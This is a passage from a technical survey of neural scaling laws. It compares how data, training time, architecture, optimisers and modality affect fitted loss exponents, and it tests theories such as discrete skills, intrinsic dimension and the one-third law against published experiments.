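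The maximum fails because larger models learn from fewer examples. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that a larger model reaches a lower loss at a fixed number of training steps, so it needs fewer steps to reach any given loss. With the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 68 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.4 nats, and one with 10 billion parameters needs about 12 billion. Under the maximum, both models would need the same number, because each has enough parameters to get below 2.4 and only data would limit its loss. Their training curves would coincide until the smaller model ran out of capacity and stopped improving.

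This rules out the maximum as a description of language models, but the theory of discrete skills could still hold without it. After their parity experiments, Michaud and colleagues suggested that model size might affect optimisation as well as capacity. If a larger network needs fewer examples to learn each skill, adding parameters lowers the loss even when data are the limit. The data threshold $\tau$ in their derivation would then depend on $N$, and the theory would have to specify how before it could predict the loss of a model limited by both parameters and data.

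## Experiments that change the data, the training time or the architecture

Fitted exponents from existing training runs are weak evidence about causes, because the data, the model and the training method all differ from one set of runs to the next. Changing one supposed cause while holding the rest fixed is a stronger test. For example, training the same model on simpler data should change the exponents if the data determine them, but not if the softmax and the transformer's layers do.

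### Random walks without a power law

Barkeshli and colleagues removed power laws from the data. They built an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being linked, with 8,192 nodes, 53,292 links and about 13 neighbours per node. A walker moves between nodes, choosing each neighbour with equal probability, and a transformer that treats each node as a token has to predict the next one. The walker visits all nodes about equally often, and correlations between its positions fade exponentially.

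They trained two-layer transformers on fresh walks of 50 nodes and kept the best result from 14 learning rates and three random initialisations. The loss still followed a power law. The parameter exponent was 1.03 ± 0.13 and the data exponent was 0.75 ± 0.01, with the ranges showing the spread between fits at different dataset and model sizes. The best exponential fit had a squared error about 7 times larger than the power law's for model size and 24 times larger for data.

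They repeated the experiment on other graphs:

| Graph | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random, 8,192 nodes, unequal link probabilities | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Scale-free, 8,192 nodes | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Random, 50,000 nodes | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Random, 50,000 nodes, unequal link probabilities | 2.17 | 0.85 |

In the scale-free graph, the number of links per node follows a power law. Adding this power law hardly changed the data exponent and changed the parameter exponent by less than two standard deviations, while the size of the graph had a far larger effect.

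These results refute the claim that a power law in the loss requires one in the data. They don't show that language gets its power law in the same way, because learning a random walk only requires estimating a finite table of probabilities. Barkeshli and colleagues calculated how well a learner could do by counting transitions. Each free entry in the table adds $1/(2D)$ nats to the excess loss, for a total of about $49{,}000/D$ on the main graph. Any finite table gives this exponent of 1 once there is enough data, so we should expect some kind of power law.

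The transformers' data exponent was 0.75, below 1. A counting learner would improve faster on the same walks, so the information in the data can't be the limit, which more likely comes from training. On the largest graph, the data exponent was 1.36, which is better than counting. A learner can beat counting if it knows that all neighbours are equally likely, because it then needs to see each link only once. With unequal probabilities this shortcut fails, and the exponent dropped to 0.85.

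The one-third law for training time makes no clear prediction here, because its derivation requires contexts in which the best options are nearly but not exactly tied. In an unbiased walk, the neighbours are exactly tied.

### From token pairs to real text

In a second series of experiments, Barkeshli and colleagues kept the two-layer transformer and its training settings fixed and made the text gradually more realistic. The simplest text came from a bigram model with about 33 million token pairs, which they counted in FineWeb-edu, a collection of educational web pages. They then used text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers trained on FineWeb-edu, and finally FineWeb-edu itself.

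| Training text | Estimated entropy (nats per token) | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token pairs | 5.40 | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.55 ± 0.05 |
| Generated by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.06 |
| Generated by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.05 |
| Real text | 3.18 | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 0.41 ± 0.09 |

The parameter exponent halved, and nearly all of the drop came in the first step, when the text began to depend on more than one previous token. The data exponent stayed near 0.5, declining by not much more than the spread between fits. Text from a four-layer transformer gave almost the same results as text from a two-layer one, perhaps because the models trained on the text had only two layers and could not capture the difference.

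This is the most direct evidence against the view that data change only the coefficients. The architecture, loss function and vocabulary stayed the same, yet the parameter exponent changed by a factor of two. Defenders of fixed exponents can reply that their theory describes large, well-trained models, and that predicting from a single previous token hardly requires depth.

The series also counts against the other theories. A model of token pairs never needs more than one token of context, so a growing prediction horizon can't explain its data exponent of 0.55. The skills relation predicts 0.49 for token pairs, which is close, but its predictions of 0.33 to 0.35 for the other three texts are too low.

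### Checking for a hidden 1/width law

The parameter exponents near 1 might be the architectural theory's 1/width law in disguise. In these models, one table of $V \times m$ numbers serves as both the input and the output embedding, where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $m$ is the width. The two layers add about $24m^2$ parameters, so

$$N \approx Vm + 24m^2$$

When the vocabulary is large and the model is narrow, the first term dominates and $N$ is proportional to width, so a loss that falls as 1/width also falls as $1/N$.

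The following check is an inference from the model sizes in Barkeshli and colleagues' paper, not a result they report. If the loss falls exactly as 1/width for widths from 128 to 4,096, fitting it with a power law in $N$ plus a constant gives an exponent of about 0.55 for a vocabulary of 1,000, 0.75 for 8,192 and 0.95 for 50,000.

The last value matches the 0.98 measured for token pairs, and the first is within the error for the smallest graph. On the main random graph, the measured exponent of 1.03 is about two standard deviations too high. The explanation fails for the other experiments with vocabularies of about 50,000, where the exponent was 0.50 for real text and 2.44 for the largest graph. A 1/width law may therefore explain the token-pair result, but not all the results together.

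### Removing redundant examples

Data pruning changes which examples a model sees while keeping the kind of data the same. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) argues that error falls slowly under power-law scaling because most examples in a large random sample are redundant. It analyses a simple linear classifier trained only on the most informative examples. The classifier's error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept if the share of the pool discarded increases as the pool grows. Image classifiers trained on pruned datasets also improved faster than a power law.

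The data exponent therefore depends on how researchers sample the data as well as on the task. The theory of discrete skills implies a smaller gain. Ideal pruning would keep just enough examples of each skill to learn it, so the number of skills learned would grow in proportion to $D$. The data exponent would rise from $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ to $\alpha$, or from 0.25 to 0.34 when $\alpha = 0.34$, but the curve would still be a power law.

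Pruning has had a smaller effect in practice. Sorscher and colleagues found that most existing methods of ranking examples worked poorly on ImageNet, a large image collection. The loss on FineWeb-edu, a heavily filtered text dataset, still follows a power law, but the theory requires a filter that becomes stricter as the dataset grows, and FineWeb-edu's doesn't. Strict filtering also leaves fewer distinct examples. For models trained on captioned images, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found that the best amount of filtering depends on the compute budget, because even good examples lose value when a model sees them repeatedly.

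### Separating training time from distinct data

A data exponent fitted to single-pass runs may really be an exponent for training time. Liu and colleagues, in their work on training time, call a theory static if it ties the exponent to the number of distinct tokens and dynamic if it ties it to the amount of training. Static theories, which include the geometric theory, Hutter's memorising learner and the horizon theory, describe the lowest loss a dataset allows once further training stops helping. The one-third law is dynamic. The theory of discrete skills gives the same exponent for distinct tokens and for the amount of training, while the solvable kernel models allow the two exponents to differ.

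One way to separate the two is to use the learning rate, because the training time $\tau$ is its sum over all steps. In the Pythia runs, the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak, so late tokens added much less to $\tau$ than earlier ones. Liu and Gore fitted the loss of four Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with a power law in $\tau$ plus a constant, and found exponents between 0.31 and 0.37. Liu and colleagues found similar exponents for OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

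They also compared $\tau$ with the number of steps. After they subtracted each Pythia model's constant, a single power law explained 98 per cent of the variation with $\tau$ and 93 per cent with steps. This only moderately favours training time over token count. Lowering the learning rate also reduces the noise in the weights, and that alone lowers the loss.

Liu and colleagues changed the data directly in a one-layer model, giving the inputs, or in other runs the target weights, power-law spectra of varying steepness. The loss always approached a $\tau^{-1/3}$ decay. When they replaced the softmax and cross-entropy with squared error, the decay depended on the spectrum. The loss fell exponentially when the input spectrum was flat, and as a power law with an exponent of about one half when the spectrum fell as $k^{-2}$. This shows that a softmax can make an exponent insensitive to the data.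 But the model always trained on fresh examples, so these experiments don't test what happens when distinct data run out.

### Training on the same text more than once

Repeating data allows a cleaner test, because researchers can hold the number of steps fixed while changing the number of distinct tokens. Chai and Xiong did this in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), using models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, trained on web text for 1 to 16 passes. For each model size and token budget, the runs differed only in how much of the text was new.

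Let $R$ be the number of passes, $U$ the number of unique tokens and $N$ the number of parameters including embeddings. Compared with a run of equal length on fresh text, repetition raised the loss by about

$$\Delta L = 0.0203\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(R-1)N}{U}$$

The loss here is in bits per byte of text, and 0.01 bits per byte is roughly 0.03 nats per token. For a model with few embedding parameters, the formula gives these costs:

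| Passes | 20 training tokens per parameter | 300 training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Under 0.002 | Under 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.012 | Under 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.061 | 0.003 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 0.016 |

Chai and Xiong also found that a repeated token in the second pass improved the model as much as 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. If the number of distinct examples had been the main limit after one pass, as the static theories assume, a second pass should have helped very little. The result suggests that the data exponents from single-pass runs, including the Chinchilla runs, are mostly exponents for training time. If so, the horizon theory's predictions should be compared with experiments that tune the number of passes, such as those on TinyStories and WikiText.

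Taking more steps helps less as the training text repeats. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about five passes at 20 training tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. With the amount of unique text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Past the best combination of size and passes, any further compute raised the predicted loss. This limits Liu's claim that developers can keep lowering the loss by taking more steps. Liu makes the claim only for datasets that are large and diverse enough, but doesn't specify how large.

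*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes an earlier formula in which repeated tokens count as a diminishing amount of fresh data, up to a ceiling. Under this formula, repetition can stop lowering the loss but can't raise it. However, Chai and Xiong found that about a quarter of the repeated runs for which they had a comparison ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Adding a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla formula cut the typical fitting error from 13 to 3 per cent.

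Token counts alone don't determine the loss, either. When training repeated each section of the text before starting the next, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when the same number of repeats was spread out.

Theory gives some support to the idea that larger datasets tolerate more repetition. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) finds that in linear regression, the number of useful passes over the data grows with the logarithm of dataset size in the simplest case, and as a power of that size when the data follow Zipf's law.

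Altered copies of existing examples can also substitute for new data. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) studies networks that predict the forces on atoms, some of which trained for 100 passes on 1 per cent of the data. When the examples were altered between passes, the loss followed the same power law in compute as single-pass training on the full dataset, with an exponent of about 0.14. The loss followed a power law only early in training when the examples were repeated unchanged. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, when fine-tuning on examples of long written reasoning, more passes can work better than more data at equal compute. But fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned the language, so this result has little bearing on pretraining exponents.

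### Width, depth and parameterization

The architectural theory makes separate predictions for width and depth. Liu and colleagues, in their work on depth, tested them on about 200 of the Chinchilla runs with the formula

$$L - E = c_m\,m^{-\alpha_m} + c_\ell\,\ell^{-\alpha_\ell} + c_D\,D^{-\alpha_D}$$

where $m$ is width and $\ell$ is depth. All seven constants were free. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data, against predictions of 1, 1 and one third.

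The width result is close to the prediction. The depth result is less precise, but it is six standard errors below the exponent of 3 that a fully trained network following a smooth path would have. However, the Chinchilla models were not designed to test shape. Wider models were usually deeper too, so the fit has to separate the two effects using fairly small differences in shape. Liu and Gore found that the Farseer models also fit one-third laws for parameters and data, but width is exactly proportional to depth in that family, so those runs can't separate the two effects. A better experiment would train models of equal size with very different shapes.

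Training settings can change the exponents even when the architecture stays the same. In Barkeshli and colleagues' two-layer models on real text, the parameter exponent was about 0.35 in the standard setup and 0.50 under maximal update parameterization (μP), while the data exponent was lower under μP. In their four-layer models, the parameter exponent likewise rose from 0.39 to 0.51 and the data exponent fell from 0.55 to 0.36. Context length and batch size also differed between the setups, so μP may not be the cause.

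Under the Chinchilla formula, the best loss for a given compute budget has an exponent of $\alpha_N\alpha_D/(\alpha_N+\alpha_D)$. This exponent is 0.21 and 0.22 for the two-layer models, and 0.23 and 0.21 for the four-layer models. The new setup therefore changed how the models benefited from parameters and from data, but hardly changed how fast they improved with compute.

### New architectures

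Liu and Gore predict that several newer designs will change only the coefficients. These include looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers several times, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports changes in the exponent itself.

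Their largest improvement came from making the network deeper during training. They divided a transformer into an opening, a core and a closing section, and increased the number of passes through the core partway through the run. They fitted a separate recipe for scaling up each architecture, because poor settings at large sizes can look like a worse exponent. At $10^{20}$ operations, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to match the model that grew by adding new layers, and 1.36 times as much to match the one whose added passes shared their weights. It needed 1.25 times as much to match a third version, which did not grow but rescaled the network's internal vector between sections and added back the output of the opening section.

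All three factors increased with scale, whereas a change in the coefficient alone would leave them constant. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues then trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the compute of the largest run in their fit. Its loss matched the predicted curve, and its advantage over a standard transformer was a factor of 1.8. They project a factor of 2.7 at $10^{25}$ operations.

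This is good evidence that architecture can change the slope, but the change is small. If both architectures have the same irreducible loss, a factor that grows from 1.55 to 2.7 over five orders of magnitude means the compute exponent is only about 5 per cent larger. Halving the reducible loss would then take about 52 times the compute, instead of the 64 times required under the one-sixth law. A difference this small could also come from a slight error in the fitted irreducible loss. The result still counts against the strict version of universality, in which the exponents of ordinary transformers don't change at all. Looping fits the prediction better, since sharing weights did not by itself improve the exponent.

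Architecture also affects how much models overfit repeated data. When Chen, Vegesna and colleagues trained models for ten passes on 100 million tokens, more loops reduced overfitting, and the best number of loops rose with compute.

Larger changes of architecture have produced clearer differences. Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers had a better parameter exponent than LSTMs, an older design that makes less use of distant text. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) cites a similar result for neural force fields, where networks with the symmetries of physical space built in had steeper scaling slopes than networks without them. These cases suggest that an exponent can depend on the data and the architecture together, through whether the model can use a particular kind of structure in the data.

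### New optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Changing it leaves the data and architecture the same, so any effect on the exponent would have to come from training. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, the usual choice for language models, with four newer optimisers in more than 250 training runs, using models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

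Fitting the Chinchilla formula separately for each optimiser gave quite different exponents. The parameter and data exponents were 0.49 and 0.38 for AdamW, 0.40 and 0.27 for Muon, and 0.34 and 0.24 for Scion. The fitted irreducible loss was also lower for the two newer optimisers, at 1.90 nats for Muon and 1.80 for Scion, against 2.11 for AdamW. The irreducible loss is supposed to be a property of the text, so the smaller exponents probably offset the lower irreducible losses in the fits, and they may not mean that the newer optimisers scale worse. Leaving out single runs also shifted the fitted constants considerably but hardly changed the predicted losses.

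Volkova and colleagues got more stable results by using the same exponents for all five optimisers and giving each optimiser its own constant factors to multiply the effective number of parameters and tokens. This formula also predicted the losses of larger runs much better. This is some evidence that changing the optimiser changes only the coefficients, but the formula assumes equal exponents, so it can't measure a small difference between them. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues cite studies in which Muon was about 40 per cent more compute-efficient than AdamW across scales, as long as researchers scaled Muon's settings correctly.

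In simpler models, the optimiser can change the slope substantially. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) trained regression models with fixed random features. For a data spectrum resembling that of natural language, the parameter exponent was about 0.12 with gradient descent and 0.31 with natural gradient descent, which rescales each update according to how sensitive the model is to changes in different directions. This is consistent with the kernel theories, in which plain gradient descent learns weak patterns very slowly. They do not settle whether the effect also occurs in large language models, and they note recent evidence that the advantage of such optimisers may shrink with scale.

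Networks can differ internally even when one has a constant advantage in loss over another. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* measured how a transformer's use of the dimensions in its feed-forward layers grows with model size, and found that the growth exponents depended on the optimiser.

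## Whether exponents agree across language, images and other kinds of data

The theories make opposite predictions about whether the exponents change when the same architecture learns a different kind of data. If the exponents depend on the data's intrinsic dimension, use frequencies or correlations, they should differ between images, video and text, and researchers should be able to calculate them from the data before training. If they depend on the architecture and loss function, transformers should have similar exponents wherever the distributions they learn are sharply peaked. These should be about one third for parameters and training time, and about one sixth for compute.

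Liu and colleagues tested the prediction for training time outside language, on a small network that classifies MNIST digits, and the network's loss also fell as $\tau^{-1/3}$. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the prediction to attention layers, which also contain softmax functions. Each softmax that has to approach a peaked distribution can add its own $\tau^{-1/3}$ term to the loss, so a transformer whose outputs are not peaked could still follow the one-third law.

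### Exponents fitted with an irreducible loss

In 2020, Henighan and colleagues trained similar transformers on images, video, mathematics problems and images paired with captions. They turned images into tokens either by using one token for each colour value of each pixel, with 256 possible values, or by using a separate network to compress a 64×64 image into a grid of codes. For text, they reported an earlier parameter exponent of 0.070, which was fitted without an irreducible loss term, so the table below uses the refitted Chinchilla values. The audio values come from *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026), which trained models on sequences that mix audio and text tokens.

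| Data | Parameter exponent | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Images, 16×16 codes | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Images, 32×32 codes | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Images generated from captions | 0.16 (image part) | 0.15 (image and caption) |
| Video, 16 frames of 16×16 codes | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.16 | 0.17 |
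| Text, Chinchilla refit | 0.35 | 0.18 (calculated) |
| Audio | 0.68 | 0.27 (calculated) |

The calculated values combine the parameter exponents with data exponents of 0.37 for text and 0.44 for audio.

### How much of the spread comes from the data

The parameter exponents differ by a factor of five, partly because of how researchers fitted them. In 2020, the loss on text seemed to fall more slowly with model size than the loss on any kind of image, but it falls faster than all of them when the fit includes an irreducible loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that nearly all studies report a compute exponent of about 0.05 when they leave out the irreducible loss. That exponent describes the slope of the total loss, so the agreement is not evidence that the reducible loss has a universal exponent.

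Including an irreducible loss term in the fit doesn't guarantee a correct exponent either. A mathematics problem determines its answer, so the true irreducible loss is zero, yet the two mathematics fits gave values of 0.28 and 0.14 nats. The test problems were harder than those in training, so these nonzero values may reflect a failure to generalise.

As another check, the Chinchilla formula implies that the compute exponent divided by the parameter exponent equals the exponent for how the best model size grows with compute. For 16×16 images, the ratio is 0.73 and the measured exponent is 0.75. For video, the values are 0.58 and 0.71, and for mathematics they are 1.06 and 0.69. A ratio above 1 is impossible under the formula, so either the formula or at least one of the mathematics exponents is wrong. Henighan and colleagues trust their compute trends more than their parameter trends because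 their largest models had not fully converged.

The compute exponents agree better with the architectural theory. Most of those in the table are within 0.03 of one sixth. The main exceptions are audio and the more detailed images.

The image results are the best evidence that the data affect the exponents, because the pictures, architecture, loss function and fitting method stayed the same while the resolution changed. Raising the resolution from 8×8 to 32×32 pixels nearly halved both exponents. The smallest models did unusually badly at the higher resolutions, but that would make the curve steeper. Incomplete training of the largest models could have flattened it.

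The smooth-function theory can explain this result, since a more detailed image should have a higher intrinsic dimension. If the parameter exponent is $4/d$, the dimension rises from about 17 to 31 while the number of colour values rises 16-fold. But nobody measured these dimensions separately.

Defenders of fixed exponents could argue that pixel values are too unpredictable for the one-third law, but this explanation does not fit the results well. A rough calculation with Liu and colleagues' method puts the boundary of the peaked regime, where the law should hold, at an average entropy of about 2 nats for 256 colour values. The fitted irreducible losses for images were above this, at 3.1, 2.6 and 2.2 nats as resolution increased. However, the 32×32 images were closest to the peaked regime and had the parameter exponent furthest from one third. Video and mathematics were well inside the regime,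 yet their parameter exponents were 0.24 and 0.16, also below one third. Henighan and colleagues increased width and depth together, so the architectural prediction of one third should apply to these models.

Resolution alone changes the exponents as much as switching between images, video and mathematics does, so these experiments can't separate the effect of the kind of data from that of how researchers represent it. The gap between text and images is also hard to interpret, because the Chinchilla fits count embedding parameters and Henighan and colleagues' fits don't.

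Modalities differ in how the loss changes along the context, and this difference doesn't depend on fitted exponents. In text and video, the loss falls along the context as a power law plus a constant. In images read row by row, it is highest for the first pixels and near the centre. The horizon theory requires uncertainty to fall steadily as context grows, so it can't explain why image models also have scaling laws, though it could still be correct for text.

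### The best model size for a given budget

The most consistent result from 2020 was that the best model size grew as compute to a power between 0.64 and 0.75 in every domain. Henighan and colleagues called this exponent nearly universal. But it depends only on the ratio of the data exponent to the parameter exponent, so it could be the same in every domain even if those two exponents varied between domains. The smooth-function and architectural theories both give 0.5 for any dimension, and the skills relation gives 0.45 to 0.47 for parameter exponents between 0.13 and 0.24, all below the measured range.

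Later measurements don't support a common value of 0.7. Hoffmann and colleagues found about 0.5 for text, and the audio fit implies 0.39. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) argues that an earlier study of next-pixel prediction at several resolutions, apparently Henighan and colleagues', overestimated the benefit of larger models. That study used the loss partway through long runs to estimate the final loss of shorter ones, but a run planned to end earlier would normally have lowered its learning rate by then and reached a lower loss. Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count could matter too, since a 32×32 image has 3,072 positions with an embedding each, and the smallest models had only about 10,000 other parameters.

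The audio result is a useful test of how the parameter and data exponents are related, because its parameter exponent is large. The skills relation predicts a data exponent of 0.41, equality predicts 0.68 and the architectural theory predicts 0.33. The measured value is 0.44. This favours the skills relation, but the exponents were fitted to smaller models, and the final models, with up to 4 billion parameters, had lower losses than the fit predicted. The paper suggests that the exponents improve with scale or that the fitted irreducible loss is too high. If the irreducible loss is too high, both exponents are probably overestimates.

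### Predicting exponents from the dimension of images

Measuring the intrinsic dimension independently gives a stricter test than comparing exponents. Sharma and Kaplan tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained convolutional networks with about 5,000 to 70,000 parameters, averaged 40 runs at each size, and found that $4/\alpha_N$ matched the measured dimension quite well. Even these small networks overfitted somewhat, which makes the exponent uncertain. Three other image datasets gave less clear power laws. Sharma and Kaplan also cite separate studies of stronger networks on CIFAR-10 that found an exponent of about 0.5 for the error rate and a dimension of about 8. Those values fit the formula, but they come from different networks.

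Bahri and colleagues changed the task and the images separately. They merged the classes of CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, into broader categories. This changed the networks' performance but had no visible effect on the data exponent. But adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images changed the exponent strongly. Bahri and colleagues suggest that networks mostly learn the structure of the images, whatever the labels are.

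This supports a link between the exponent and the input data, but it is hard to reconcile with Sharma and Kaplan's idea that networks keep only the features their task needs. A network that no longer has to tell a maple from an oak could discard some features, which might lower the dimension and raise the exponent. The noise result is also ambiguous, because noise makes some images impossible to classify with certainty. That raises the irreducible loss, and a fit that omits this loss would give a smaller exponent.

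Architecture affected the data exponent as well. It rose with network width up to a critical width, while depth had a milder effect.

### Predicting exponents from the dimension of text

Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 dimensions for GPT-2, whereas an exponent of 0.076, fitted without an irreducible loss term, gave a prediction of 53. An exponent of 0.34 would imply only 12, making the mismatch much larger.

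Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, derived a different formula. They assume only that the target function has a limited slope, so the error from having $N$ parameters is proportional to $N^{-2/d}$. Estimating those parameters from $D$ examples adds an error of roughly $N/D$. The two errors are equal when $N = D^{d/(d+2)}$, which gives

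$$\alpha_N = \frac{2}{d}, \qquad \alpha_D = \frac{2}{d+2} = \frac{\alpha_N}{1+\alpha_N}$$

The theory of discrete skills predicts the same relation, so a data exponent below the parameter exponent, as in the audio models, is not evidence for that theory in particular. Bahri and colleagues get equal exponents because they consider networks that fit every training example exactly.

To test the formula, Havrilla and Liao trained models with 125 million parameters on web text, database code and TinyStories. They estimated the dimension from the models' final-layer activations. The formula's predictions were within 0.02 of the measured data exponents, which were between 0.10 and 0.15. It also correctly predicted that models would improve fastest on TinyStories and slowest on web text.

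The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the predicted exponent changes slowly with dimension. Any dimension from about 12 to 18 gives a data exponent between 0.10 and 0.14. Havrilla and Liao's estimate of one dataset's dimension rose from 15.6 to 20.0 when they used a larger model, and fell from 15.9 to 12.9 when they used longer sequences. These shifts can change the predicted exponent as much as the differences between datasets do.

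The predicted parameter exponents matched measurements less well. A dimension of 15.6 implies an exponent of 0.13, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076. None of these fits includes an irreducible loss.

Two theories predict different exponents for the TinyStories dataset, and each matches its own experiments. Havrilla and Liao's formula successfully predicted an exponent below 0.15, while *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicted and measured about 0.18. The training procedures differed, and the two measurements differ by more than the error that Havrilla and Liao report for their predictions.

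Two newer papers add little independent support. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) measured the dimension and then used the scaling exponents to estimate how smooth the target function is. The estimate from varying model size did not quite match the estimate from varying the amount of data. According to the paper, this is expected because the two experiments measure different parts of the error, but allowing smoothness to be adjusted also makes it harder to test whether the dimension explains the exponents. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses published exponents to infer that language has about 5.7 dimensions. That calculation assumes the theory is true, so it can't test the theory.

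### Why estimates of high dimension are unreliable

The estimates for text range from 13 to more than 90 because high dimensions are very hard to measure. The nearest-neighbour methods assume that data is evenly spread between a point and its nearest neighbours. With 10,000 random points in a 10-dimensional cube, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about a third as far away as an average point. In 90 dimensions, it is about three quarters as far away. The "nearby" points are then spread across the dataset, so the dataset's edges and curvature distort the estimate.

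The signal is also tiny. The second-nearest neighbour is typically only 0.77 per cent further away than the nearest in 90 dimensions, and 0.70 per cent further in 100. Small variations in density can easily hide that difference, and averaging over more points doesn't remove the bias they cause.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the methods on artificial data with up to 128 dimensions. The dimension estimates were usually too low for cubes, which have sharp edges, and often too high for curved surfaces. They did not consistently rise or fall as the number of points grew, but using more neighbours usually lowered them.

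For text, the estimated dimension also depends on which tokens researchers compare. Sharma and Kaplan's estimate of at least 90 used one token from each of 10,000 texts. When they used 1,024 tokens from a single passage, the estimate was about 7, and they concluded that a single dimension may not describe the data well. Havrilla and Liao took 32 tokens from each document and used 20 neighbours per token. If many of those neighbours came from the same document, that could partly explain their lower estimates.

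### Board games

Board games can be used to test the skills theory with frequencies that come from the rules of the game. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) studied AlphaZero, a system that learns by playing against itself, on Connect Four and Pentago. In these games, the $k$-th most common board position had a frequency proportional to $k^{-s}$, with $s$ between 0.8 and 1.0.

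Random play also produced a power law, so the power law doesn't depend on strategy. If every position allows $b$ moves, there are $b^t$ positions after $t$ moves, and each occurs in a fraction $b^{-t}$ of games. A position's frequency is then roughly inversely proportional to its rank.

These frequencies can't produce the scaling law directly, because the skills theory predicts a parameter exponent of $s-1$, which would be zero or negative here. Neumann and Gros treat board positions only as stand-ins for skills. They also measure playing strength, which rises as a power of model size, so their exponents aren't comparable with those for loss.

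They then changed how randomly the trained Connect Four agents chose moves. This changed both the position frequencies and the exponent for playing strength, even in a range where the agents' preference for the best moves stayed the same. The exponents for position frequency and playing strength changed together, but the relationship was not linear, as the skills theory predicts it should be. At the lowest randomness settings, a few repeated games supplied 75 to 90 per cent of the positions, so it is unclear how much the rest of the distribution mattered.

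The order of learning fits the theory better. Networks predicted the outcome more accurately from common positions than from rare ones, even though common positions occur early in the game and take a search program exponentially longer to solve. Frequency therefore mattered more than how hard a position is to solve by search. But the error rose smoothly as positions became rarer, whereas the theory predicts a sharp step between learned and unlearned skills.

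In Checkers and Oware, playing strength rose with model size and then fell, a pattern called inverse scaling. Players in both games remove pieces until the board is nearly empty, and many games end in the same few positions. This makes some late positions among the most common, which produces a bump in Oware's frequency curve. Larger Oware networks did better on late positions but worse on early ones, which matter more for winning.

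The frequencies alone don't explain the decline, because in the skills theory a larger network keeps the common skills and adds rarer ones. The largest Oware network first improved on early positions and then got worse. Neumann and Gros suggest that it forgot the early positions because their correct values kept changing as the agents improved, while the outcomes of late positions were nearly fixed. This problem is specific to learning from self-play, and the link between unusual frequencies and inverse scaling is based on only four games.

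## The shape of loss curves for individual tokens

Scaling exponents describe the average loss over many tokens, and an average can't show whether learning is sudden or gradual. If a larger model lowers the average loss on 1,000 tokens by 0.1 nats, every token might have improved by 0.1 nats, or 100 tokens might have improved by 1 nat while the other 900 stayed the same. Researchers can tell these cases apart with per-token loss curves, each of which plots the loss on one token in one document against model size, data or training time.

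In the simplest version of the discrete-skills theory, the loss curve for a single token has one step. The loss stays flat until the model learns the skill required to predict the token, and it drops later for tokens that require rarer skills. If a network instead approximates a smooth function, or if its features overlap less as it gets wider, the loss on most tokens should fall a little with each increase in size. These curves could still wobble, because an approximation that improves on average can get worse at a single point.

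In the horizon theory, the loss on a token that depends on a distant word falls once the model has enough data to use context at that distance. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* measures how correlations decay with distance in TinyStories. Given that decay, a token that depends on a word 64 places back should require about 39 times as much data as one that depends on a word 8 places back.

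How sudden a drop looks also depends on the horizontal axis. In a model with a fixed kernel, the error in one pattern decays exponentially with training time. On a logarithmic time axis, this smooth decay looks like a step, with the error falling from 90 to 10 per cent of its starting value while training time grows 22-fold. A step on such a plot is evidence of a discrete skill only if it spans much less than a 22-fold increase in training time.

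### Token losses in the Pythia models

Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of several Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. The loss dropped at a single model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes.

Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. But they added little to the average loss, which came mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats), where the model gave the correct token a probability between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000. The losses did not fall into the two groups seen in multitask sparse parity, where a network either solves a subtask or guesses.

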